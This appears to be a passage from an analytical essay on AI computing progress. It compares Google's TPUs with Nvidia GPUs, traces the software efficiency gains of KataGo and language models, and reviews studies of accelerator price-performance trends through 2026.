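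The first TPU's design also had room to improve. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have made the chip about three times as fast on the average workload, for roughly 10 watts more. Their estimate came from a model of the chip that matched its measured behavior to within about 10%. Google could have had this further gain, more than one and a half doublings, without smaller transistors if the engineers had taken longer than 15 months.

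Google's response-time limits also increased the TPU's lead. The developers of the first fully connected network required that 99% of answers arrive within 7 milliseconds. Chips work most efficiently on large batches of examples, but large batches take longer to finish. To meet the limit, the K80 had to use small batches and reached 37% of its best throughput, while the TPU reached 80%. At those settings the TPU was 16.7 times as fast as the K80. Without the limit, by the study's figures, the TPU produced 280,000 answers per second and the K80 produced 36,465, a ratio of 7.7. About one of the four doublings on this network therefore came from the response-time limit, which matters when someone is waiting for a search result but does not apply to training.

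Comparing 8-bit operations with 32-bit ones would be unfair on a specification sheet, but it is fair here because each chip ran the same networks and the 8-bit versions were about as accurate. A stronger objection to the comparison is that other chips could have used short numbers too. Jouppi and colleagues rewrote one network for 8-bit arithmetic on the CPU, which made it about 3.5 times as fast. If all six networks had sped up that much, the TPU's lead over the CPU in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The difference is 1.8 doublings, which came from shorter numbers and did not require a dedicated chip.

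The study contains little information about price. Google does not publish what it pays for chips, so the engineers used watts as a stand-in for the total cost of owning and running a server, which is correlated with power. This is a rough substitute because it leaves out the cost of designing a chip, which is high per chip for a company that makes few, and the maker's profit included in a GPU's price. The TPU also saved little power when lightly loaded. At a tenth of its full workload it still drew 88% of its full power, compared with 66% for the K80, so its lead per watt would have been about a quarter smaller on lightly used servers.

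The largest gap in the evidence concerns training. The first TPU could do nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's computing, because self-play only requires running the network. Most AI projects had no comparable use for the chip because they trained on fixed collections of text or images, which still required GPUs.

### Training chips and Tensor Cores

Training demands more of a chip than inference does. The computer has to keep each layer's results until it has worked out the corrections to the weights. It also adds up many tiny changes to the weights, which 8-bit numbers tend to lose. In a large run, all the chips must exchange their corrections before the next step.

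Researchers had built neural-network chips long before Google did. From 1995, one group used a chip called T0 in 25 workstations for speech recognition. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it trained networks 20 times as fast as an ordinary workstation and ran them 25 times as fast, a gain of more than four doublings. General-purpose chips later overtook T0, so Babcock's "one-time gain" had already been made and lost once, starting two decades before the TPU.

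Google introduced its first training chip, TPU v2, in 2017. It kept the systolic array but used smaller grids of 128 by 128 units, because many networks had left parts of the first TPU's larger grid unused. Its outside memory was 20 times as fast as the first TPU's, which dealt with the main bottleneck. The grids used a new 16-bit format, bfloat16, which covers the same range of sizes as a 32-bit format with fewer significant digits. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. Bfloat16 has 8 and the standard 16-bit format has 11, so a bfloat16 multiplier needs about half the area (8² ÷ 11² ≈ 0.53).

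Google also built links into each chip so that up to 256 chips could work as one machine, or up to 1,024 with TPU v3 in 2018. Four of the six production programs that Google tested ran almost 1,024 times as fast on 1,024 chips as on one, at 96% to 99% of perfect efficiency. Specialization thus helped increase both the speed of each chip and the number of chips in a run, which had been the main source of growth up to AlphaGo Zero.

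TPU v3 improved on TPU v2 without a new fabrication process. It had twice as many grids on a chip only 6% larger, and a faster clock. Its peak speed was 2.7 times as high, and it ran a set of standard training tests 1.8 times as fast. But it could also draw 1.6 times as much power, so the gain per watt on those tests was small.

Nvidia put the same idea into its GPUs. The V100, announced in May 2017, five months before AlphaGo Zero, contained hundreds of Tensor Cores. A Tensor Core is a small circuit that multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third table in one operation. Like the TPU's grid, it uses each number it reads in many multiplications, though fewer than a large grid does. The rest of the chip was still a GPU that could run any program.

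The V100's peak speed for neural networks was about 120 trillion operations per second, compared with 21 trillion for the P100 a year earlier, an increase of 2.5 doublings in one generation. Some of the increase came from slightly smaller transistors and a larger chip, but most came from Tensor Cores. The V100 was about eight times as fast with them as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. People who trained networks on GPUs therefore got much of the gain from dedicated circuits at about the same time as Google did.

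By 2019 TPUs and GPUs were about equally fast at training. On five standard tests that Google and Nvidia both entered, TPU v3 was on average 1.8 times as fast as TPU v2, and the V100 GPU was 1.9 times as fast. On Google's own production programs, TPU v3 was 4.5 times as fast as the V100, but mainly because Google's programmers had not adapted those programs to use 16-bit numbers on GPUs. TPUs had a clearer advantage in price and power use. Google's cloud service charged 1.6 to 2.9 times as much for a V100 as for a TPU, and the V100 system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power.

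The measurements therefore support the first premise only in part. For inference in 2015, the TPU was far more than four times as fast as the GPU Google had. For training in 2019, the TPU and GPU were about equally fast, because the GPU by then had its own dedicated circuits. AI did gain several doublings from such circuits, but TPUs were soon not the only chips that had them.

### TPUs and GPUs in 2025 and 2026

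For some years afterward, Google's chips had lower rated peak speeds than Nvidia's best, but the gap has narrowed, according to *TPUv7*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The fourth and fifth generations of TPU had much lower peaks than Nvidia's leading GPUs. The sixth, Trillium, came close to Nvidia's H100 but arrived two years later. The seventh, Ironwood, is about 10% below Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 in both peak speed and memory bandwidth.

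Ironwood's advantage is cost. Patel and colleagues estimate that owning and running one costs Google about 44% less than a GB200, and that a customer who rents from Google might pay up to 30% less. On those estimates, a dollar spent on Ironwood buys 1.6 times as many peak operations for Google and 1.3 times as many for the customer, or 0.7 and 0.4 of a doubling. Part of the difference comes from profit margins, because Nvidia sells its hardware for about four times what it costs to make, while Google pays a smaller margin to Broadcom, which helps design the TPU. Google's advantage would therefore shrink if Nvidia cut its prices, even if neither chip changed. Patel and colleagues think that the threat of buying TPUs had already saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia hardware.

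They also expect skilled users to get closer to peak performance on TPUs, reaching 40% utilization compared with 30% on GPUs. At those utilization rates, useful training operations would cost Anthropic, a large TPU customer, about half as much on TPUs as on Nvidia's newer GB300. However, the 40% is an assumption and the 30% is a rule of thumb.

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gave the first third-party measurements of Ironwood running networks. The test used Qwen3.5, an open language model with 397 billion weights, in an 8-bit format on every chip. According to Bu Shuqing's account of the test for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, when each user received 20 tokens (pieces of words) per second, an Ironwood chip produced 9,364 tokens per second in total and Nvidia's B200 produced 8,903. Ironwood was thus only 5% faster, but it produced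 50% more tokens per dollar, almost entirely because of its lower price.

Even that advantage depends on the setting. At some response times the B200 delivered more per dollar. Nvidia's chips also did better when they used 4-bit numbers, for which Ironwood has no circuits. At some speeds, a rack of GB300 chips delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood when some chips processed prompts and others generated answers. The TPU software did not yet support this technique in the test.

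Public comparisons for training have been scarcer, partly because Google often stayed out of them. MLPerf, an industry contest, measures how long a system takes to train a network to a set accuracy and has separate tests for inference. Google entered only one test in the fifth version of the training contest, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. Google also kept Ironwood out of an inference round, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

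Google returned to MLPerf Training in November 2026 with ten results on Ironwood and on Nvidia GPUs (Google, 2026). Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, judged that Google was keeping pace with Nvidia. But Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, points out that only Nvidia had results in every test. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its newest system, Vera Rubin, was up to twice as fast as the previous one. Google's TPU 8t, a training chip from April 2026, is not meant to match Vera Rubin's raw speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, Vera Rubin is roughly three times as fast per socket.

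On this evidence, the gain has spread to all the leading accelerators, including GPUs, so a company that trains on GPUs today is already using dedicated neural-network circuits. The TPU's fifteenfold lead in speed over a GPU in 2015 had disappeared by 2019. Its remaining advantage is perhaps half a doubling in computing per dollar, or up to one doubling for Google itself.

The third premise, that such gains run out, is harder to judge. Google's designers have kept finding them. Trillium has about the same area as the chip before it and is made with the same fabrication process, yet it has twice the peak performance and uses much less power. Patel and colleagues credit its larger grids, which returned to the first TPU's size of 256 by 256 units. In 2026 Google specialized further by making separate chips for training and inference. ServeTheHome explains that circuits needed for only one of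 these jobs would waste area and power on a chip doing the other. The inference chip, the TPU 8i, has three times as much on-chip memory as Ironwood and, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, 80% higher performance per dollar.

Some of this progress comes from using shorter numbers, as it did in 2015. A full cluster of TPU 8t chips has nearly three times the peak speed of an Ironwood cluster, according to StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. But the TPU 8t figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the gain at equal precision is less than 1.5-fold. Designers can halve the number of bits only twice more, from four to two and then to one.

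## Later programs that matched AlphaGo Zero with less computing

By early 2019, three groups had built very strong programs of the same kind on GPUs, and one of them used far less computing. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero's strength did not depend on Google's chips. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so the three programs could not play against it. Their makers compared them with human professionals and with one another. These comparisons make it likely, but not certain, that the programs reached AlphaGo Zero's level.

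### ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo

Facebook built ELF OpenGo, and volunteers who donated time on their own GPUs trained Leela Zero. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo and compared all three programs in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the source of most of the figures below. The result against professionals comes from *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020).

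| Program | Hardware | Training time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days (74 GPU-years) | Beat professional players |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' GPUs | Several years | Last networks well above ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo | 26–27 V100 GPUs on average | 19 days (1.4 GPU-years) | Beat ELF OpenGo in 60–64% of games |

If its GPUs ran at 33% of their peak, ELF OpenGo used about 1,070 petaflop/s-days of computing, three times as much as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, which trained a network of about the same size. ELF's success showed only that an organization with enough GPUs could train such a program without TPUs.

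Volunteers trained Leela Zero without a company's data center, although they had some help from Facebook. At various points they also trained it on games played by the networks of Facebook's ELF program, which probably sped up the learning. Bugs slowed the learning during the first 10% to 15% of the run.

KataGo reached the level of a strong professional in less than two days and superhuman strength within eight. To rate it, Wu ran about 21,000 games among versions of the three programs, with 1,600 search steps per move. He then held three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF. KataGo won 239 games in the match where both had the same number of search steps. It won 246 and 254 in the two matches where both had the same time per move on one V100. The timed matches show that KataGo's wins did not come from using a slower network that needed more computing.

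Wu's best-known result is that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF's computing, a saving of 5.6 doublings. He measured this in two ways. The first was GPU time, where 74 years against 1.4 gives a ratio of 53. Both programs used the same model of GPU, so better chips cannot explain the difference. The second was to count how often each program ran its network during self-play and weight each run by a rough measure of cost:

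cost of one run ∝ number of blocks × (channels per layer)²

A block is a small group of layers, and the channels are the numbers a layer computes for each point on the board. KataGo began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels, which by this formula takes 1/24 as much computing to run as its final network of 20 blocks and 256 channels. By this count, KataGo needed about 1/50 as much computing as ELF and about 1/10 as much as Leela Zero.

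KataGo probably saved less computing relative to AlphaGo Zero than relative to ELF, because ELF used more than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. KataGo's GPUs could have done at most 62 petaflop/s-days of work, or about 20 at 33% utilization. The three-day run used about 330. If KataGo was as strong as the program that run produced, it saved at least 2.4 doublings of computing, and more likely about four.

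KataGo benefited from special circuits, the V100's Tensor Cores. Without their eightfold speedup, it might have needed up to 4,100 GPU-days instead of 513. That would still have been less than a sixth of ELF's 27,000, so better software could more than make up for losing the special circuits.

KataGo's developers also used the more efficient method to build a stronger program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the first run.

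### Where KataGo's savings came from

Wu noticed that AlphaGo Zero's two learning tasks, choosing moves and predicting the winner, place conflicting demands on the search. Each game gives only one result, so learning to predict the winner requires many games, though they can be quick. Learning better moves requires deep searches, because a shallow search rarely improves on the network's own suggestions. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest. For most of the run, a deep search took 1,000 steps and a quick one took 200. KataGo learned only from the turns with deep searches.

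KataGo also handled exploration differently. Self-play programs add random noise to the search so that they sometimes find good moves they would otherwise have ignored. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to copy all the moves the search had tried, including bad ones it had tried only because of the noise. KataGo made the search try each candidate move a minimum number of times, then left the tries wasted on bad moves out of the training data.

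Wu also trained the network to predict the opponent's next reply, the final score and which player would own each point on the board. These predictions gave it more to learn from than the game's result alone, because a mistake about who would own a corner shows which part of the board the network misjudged. Pooling layers gave the network a summary of the whole board, and some inputs described features specific to Go, such as how many free points were next to a group.

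To measure each change, Wu trained KataGo for about two days without it and recorded how much longer the weaker version took to reach the same strength:

| Change removed | Elo points lost | Extra training time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing deep and quick searches | 87 | 1.37× | 0.5 |
| Forced tries and cleaned-up training data | 53 | 1.25× | 0.3 |
| Whole-board pooling | 176 | 1.60× | 0.7 |
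| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30× | 0.4 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65× | 0.7 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55× | 0.6 |

Several changes contributed to the gain. Multiplied together, their factors give about 9.1, or 3.2 doublings. The first four changes, which might work in other games, account for 1.8 of those doublings. All the factors together still leave 2.4 doublings of the fiftyfold saving unexplained. Wu suspected that the short runs understated the gains, because several changes helped more as training went on. He also thought that differences in engineering played a part. Starting with small networks probably helped too, but he did not test KataGo without that step.

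The savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explores similar methods for chess on limited hardware and cautions that the best way to divide computing between finishing games and searching positions may not be the same in chess as in Go.

### Software gains in doublings

KataGo's saving was large but not unusual. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated how much less computing newer methods needed to match older results on several tasks. The last column below gives the hardware doublings expected under Moore's law over the same period, at one every two years.

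| Older system → newer system | Task | Saving | Period | Software doublings | Hardware doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → EfficientNet | Recognizing images | 44× | 7 years | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| ResNet → EfficientNet | Recognizing images, higher accuracy | 10× | 4 years | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Seq2Seq → Transformer | Translation | 61× | 3 years | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| GNMT → Transformer | Translation, higher quality | 9× | 1 year | 3.2 | 0.5 |
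| AlphaGo Zero → AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI Five → its rerun | Dota 2, a video game | 5× | 2 months | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Software improved faster than hardware in every row of the table. The figures for the two games are less reliable as trends, because each comes from a single research group improving its own recent work. Some of the computing OpenAI used on Dota 2 was also needed only because the game was updated during training, a problem the rerun avoided.

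The estimate for AlphaZero is probably too high. Hernandez and Brown multiplied two numbers. OpenAI had estimated that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less computing than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × (700,000 ÷ 390,000) ≈ 8

OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, fits the 40-day run. But AlphaZero played its match, which it won by 60 games to 40, against the weaker version from the three-day run. Dividing 1,860 by 4.4 gives AlphaZero a total of about 420 petaflop/s-days, of which it used about 235 to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. If that was the level of the three-day version, which took about 330 petaflop/s-days, AlphaZero reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 1.4, or half a doubling in efficiency. Most of the known software gain in Go after AlphaGo Zero would then have come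 from KataGo.

The image-recognition figures are more reliable because Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the networks themselves, but the result depends on when training stops. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have lowered the reduction in computing from 44-fold to 30-fold. The estimates exclude gains from lower-precision arithmetic, so they do not double-count gains already included in the chip measurements.

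The method cannot measure the progress that first makes a result possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an earlier game-playing method, might have needed 1,000 or more times as much computing as AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level. Nobody would have paid to run that experiment, so the table leaves out a gain of perhaps ten doublings in efficiency.

One estimate for the largest training runs multiplies the 300,000-fold growth in computing between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold improvement in software on AlexNet's task by 2018. This gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, or 23 doublings. Software provided 4.6 of these, almost as many as the five or six from faster chips and several times the one or two from the switch to TPUs. The estimate is speculative because it applies a gain in image recognition to systems that did other things.

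Software gains can also last a long time. On 1,892 optimization problems, commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with the hardware held fixed. Over the same period, hardware improved about 1,500-fold, doubling every two years. The test came from the chief executive of a solver company, who had a reason to show large gains.

### Stockfish on equal hardware

In chess, the rival was not another neural network. Stockfish searched far more positions than AlphaZero and judged each one with quick, hand-written rules, on ordinary CPUs. As gjm calculated under Yudkowsky's post, equal hardware might have been worth about 240 Elo points to Stockfish, more than AlphaZero's lead of about 100. His figure rests on these steps:

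1. AlphaZero played on four TPUs. At 180 trillion operations per second each, they had 720 trillion in total.
2. Stockfish ran on 64 threads. At a guess of 2 billion instructions per second each, it had 128 billion in total.
3. AlphaZero therefore had about 5,000 times as much processing power, or 12 doublings.
4. He remembered a doubling being worth 50 Elo points to a chess program some years earlier. He lowered this to 20 because returns diminish as programs improve.

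One of the inputs, 180 trillion, is wrong because it is the peak speed of a board with four second-generation chips, not of a single chip. Correcting it removes one or two doublings, depending on the TPU generation, and lowers Stockfish's gain by only 20 to 40 points. Stockfish would have closed the gap if each doubling had been worth just 8 to 10 points.

A bigger problem is that gjm counted a TPU's arithmetic and a CPU's instructions as equal, a step he called naive. Giving Stockfish 5,000 times as many instructions would mean running it on about 320,000 threads. Its search uses the results of earlier lines to decide which later ones to skip, so many threads would duplicate one another's work.

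Later matches avoid this problem, because they varied the thinking time instead of the hardware. In the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, published in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. In further matches, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when the handicap was larger. Ten times the thinking time is 3.3 doublings, so Stockfish needed more than that to make up the 52 points. Each doubling therefore added less than 16 points on average, somewhat below gjm's guess of 20. Stockfish would have needed a machine more than ten times as fast to draw level, even if its search had used the extra speed well.

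Neural networks can improve chess programs even without special chips. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary CPU, and it made the program much stronger. They later removed the hand-written rules altogether. These results contradict gjm's tentative conclusion, based on his estimate, that the best size for a neural network in chess might still be zero.

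### Software gains in large language models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a new source of evidence on language models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

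*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The natural logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

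Loss also falls when a developer uses more computing, so this does not mean that software improved seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the break. He argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. By his account, OpenAI then applied two years of research at once in a model from around March 2026, and followed it with larger training runs on computing capacity it had not yet used. He considers this the default explanation, though he does not claim to have proved it.

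The history of the models fits his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply, which makes the recent rate look faster by comparison. He also passes on doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the scores if it did not correct for the change. The code sample was also small, though he doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

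Anthropic's pretraining loss, which it published in December, has also fallen over time. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not capture the gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which can be large. This stage teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity became more capable at about half the speed of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The loss curve therefore does not measure a large part of software progress.

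Software progress lets effective compute keep doubling quickly even when chips improve slowly. GPU price-performance gains only about half a doubling a year. If better methods halve the computing that language models need every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, they add another 1.5 doublings a year. Together, these gains would double the effective compute available on a fixed budget about every six months. If chips stopped improving, it would still double every eight months. A company can also use a better method on all the chips it already owns, without waiting for new ones to be made and installed. But software progress still depends partly on chips, because researchers need them to test new methods.

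The eight-month figure is uncertain, partly because the same improvement can save different amounts of computing at different scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a network's weights for each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. Researchers would then measure about a seventh of a doubling in efficiency in the smaller run and two doublings in the larger one.

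The usual way of estimating software progress mixes this effect with hardware growth. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain in software. But if the company ran its 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the 2025 methods needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the apparent gain depended on having more hardware. He guesses that the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before their computing has grown much.

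Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains at a small scale. They trained models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which means efficiency doubled every 13 months. That is slower than the eight-month estimate, but within its range of 2 to 22 months.

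Their runs used about 1/16,000 as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, and both numbers could differ at the scale of today's largest models. Careful data selection helps small models more, because they have little room for useless text, while new designs may help large models more, because much of their value comes from keeping training stable across many chips, which makes large runs possible. Small experiments can fail to show that benefit at all, just as Wu's two-day tests probably didn't show the full benefit of KataGo's design.

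## Price and performance of accelerators over time

Better hardware adds further doublings to those from software. Estimates since 2017 of the doubling time for GPU price-performance range from about 1.5 years to about 5, mostly because researchers chose to measure different things.

### How to estimate a trend

An estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of chips, a numerical precision and a kind of price.
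2. Divide each chip's speed by its price, and note the year it came out.
3. Fit an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln Y = ln α + βt, and ordinary regression finds β.
4. Convert β into a yearly growth rate, e^β − 1, or a doubling time, ln 2 ÷ β.

A β of 0.35, for example, means growth of 42% a year and a doubling about every two years. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 times as long as a doubling.

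The choice of precision can affect the measured trend more than any other choice. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) tracked GPUs over 13 years and found that the price of computing fell tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, every 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and every 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-add, which does a multiplication and an addition in one step. At these rates, performance per dollar doubles every 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years, respectively. The fastest trend is the most relevant to neural networks, but Epoch AI distrusts it because the fit used only the best chip at each date, or about nine data points.

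In Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, the rate of improvement depends on which chips are counted. 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs, every 2.07 years for the 26 models that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the models that offered the best value in each month. Epoch AI suspected that the 2.07-year figure partly reflects laboratories moving to better GPUs, and considered 2.5 years a more reliable estimate of the underlying progress.

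The same chip can get cheaper after launch, and a price-performance series based on launch prices would leave out that gain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought about 25% more computing in late 2025 than in early 2023.

### The apparent slowdown of 2017

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, the best-known evidence on hardware prices suggested that their decline had already slowed. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* estimated in late 2017 that the price of the cheapest computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every 4 years over the preceding quarter-century. Computing would become about 300 times cheaper in a decade at the old rate, but only 4 to 10 times cheaper at the new one.

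The estimate had two sources. The first was a set of launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, for GPUs and a few similar processors. The second was the benchmark site PassMark. AI Impacts recovered old copies of PassMark's list of the 50 best-value GPUs and followed the chip at the 95th percentile to avoid outliers at the top. By that measure, value doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12.

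AI Impacts acknowledged problems with the quality of the data. Its researchers repeatedly got implausible results and then looked for the errors behind them, which tends to leave plausible-looking errors in place. The long-run trends also used somewhat different measures, which might explain part of the contrast.

The estimate still holds up fairly well for what it measured. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the best-value GPUs. That is a tenfold gain in 9.8 years, close to the lower end of AI Impacts' range. But the lowest price of 32-bit arithmetic was becoming a poor guide to the price of AI computing, because laboratories were moving to 16-bit numbers and to datacenter chips that offered fast connections and reliability as well as speed. AI Impacts had considered TPUs but left them out because GPUs did more operations per dollar.

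The timing of the slower trend in 32-bit prices also fits poorly with the claim that growth would slow once specialized chips had spread. AI Impacts saw no sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017, so prices were already following the slower trend before Google installed its first TPU. The trend therefore can't have been caused by the end of a one-time gain from such chips.

### Epoch AI's accelerator series

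Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators common in machine-learning experiments from 2010 to 2023. For the 33 with prices, it found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 2.9. Speed alone doubled every 2.3 years. For chips with a launch price, Epoch AI adjusted the price for inflation and spread it over two years of use. For chips available only for rent, such as TPUs, it used Google's cloud prices and assumed that 40% was profit.

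A series that tracks only 32-bit performance leaves out most of the speed AI gained from chip specialization. On average, chips with circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic ran it about 8 times as fast at 16 bits, and about 13 times as fast at 8 bits, as they ran 32-bit arithmetic. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take seven years at the rate 32-bit performance grew. Shorter numbers account for only part of the gain, because designers also added instructions for multiplying matrices and removed unnecessary data buffers.

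Epoch AI's latest study of price-performance handles precision differently. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that merely doubles its speed by halving its precision gets no credit. It also weights chips by sales. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

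On this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate in November 2026.

Growth was uneven. The figure rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly bought H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Three years of data with one such switch are a limited basis for a trend. Comparing the first and last quarters directly gives a 2.5-fold gain, or about 40% a year instead of 49%.

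### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, 2007 to 2025

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, provides the most detailed series. It covers 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025. The researchers left out consumer cards and other makers' chips, reasoning that Nvidia has over 90% of the datacenter market and that a single product line allows fairer comparisons over time. They fitted one exponential to all the GPUs and another to the fastest GPU of each year. Speeds are theoretical peaks. If a GPU had Tensor Cores for a given precision, the researchers used the Tensor Cores' speed instead of that of the ordinary circuits.

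| | All datacenter GPUs: growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Fastest GPU of each year: growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 | 68.7% | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 | 57.8% | 1.5 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.3 | 29.8% | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 | 29.6% | 2.68 |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 | 22.7% | 3.39 |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 8.45 |
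| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 | 37.5% | 2.2 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31.3% | 2.5 | 28.6% | 2.8 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 9.2 | 5.6% | 12.7 |

(For the fastest GPUs, the growth in speed per dollar is the growth in speed divided by the growth in price: 1.687 ÷ 1.227 ≈ 1.375 for 16-bit arithmetic.)

The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, but speed per dollar doubled only every two years because prices also rose. Among the fastest chips, speed grew more quickly than across the whole range, at 68.7% a year, but speed per dollar grew more slowly, at 37.5%, because prices rose more steeply. A forecast based only on the speed of the best chips would therefore overstate how quickly computing becomes cheaper.

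Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia doesn't normally publish them for its best datacenter GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. They also didn't adjust for inflation, so growth in real terms was somewhat faster than the table suggests. In Epoch AI's latest series, the adjustment raises the growth rate from 45% to 49%.

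Memory improved much more slowly than arithmetic. The rate at which a dollar's worth of GPU can fetch data from memory doubled only about every nine years. Many programs are limited by this rate, including four of the six networks in Google's first TPU study. For a program that is always limited by memory, hardware progress per dollar over these 18 years was closer to 8% a year than to 41%. Programmers can partly reduce this limit by reusing each number more often after fetching it, but the reuse needed to keep a GPU busy with 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every two and a half years.

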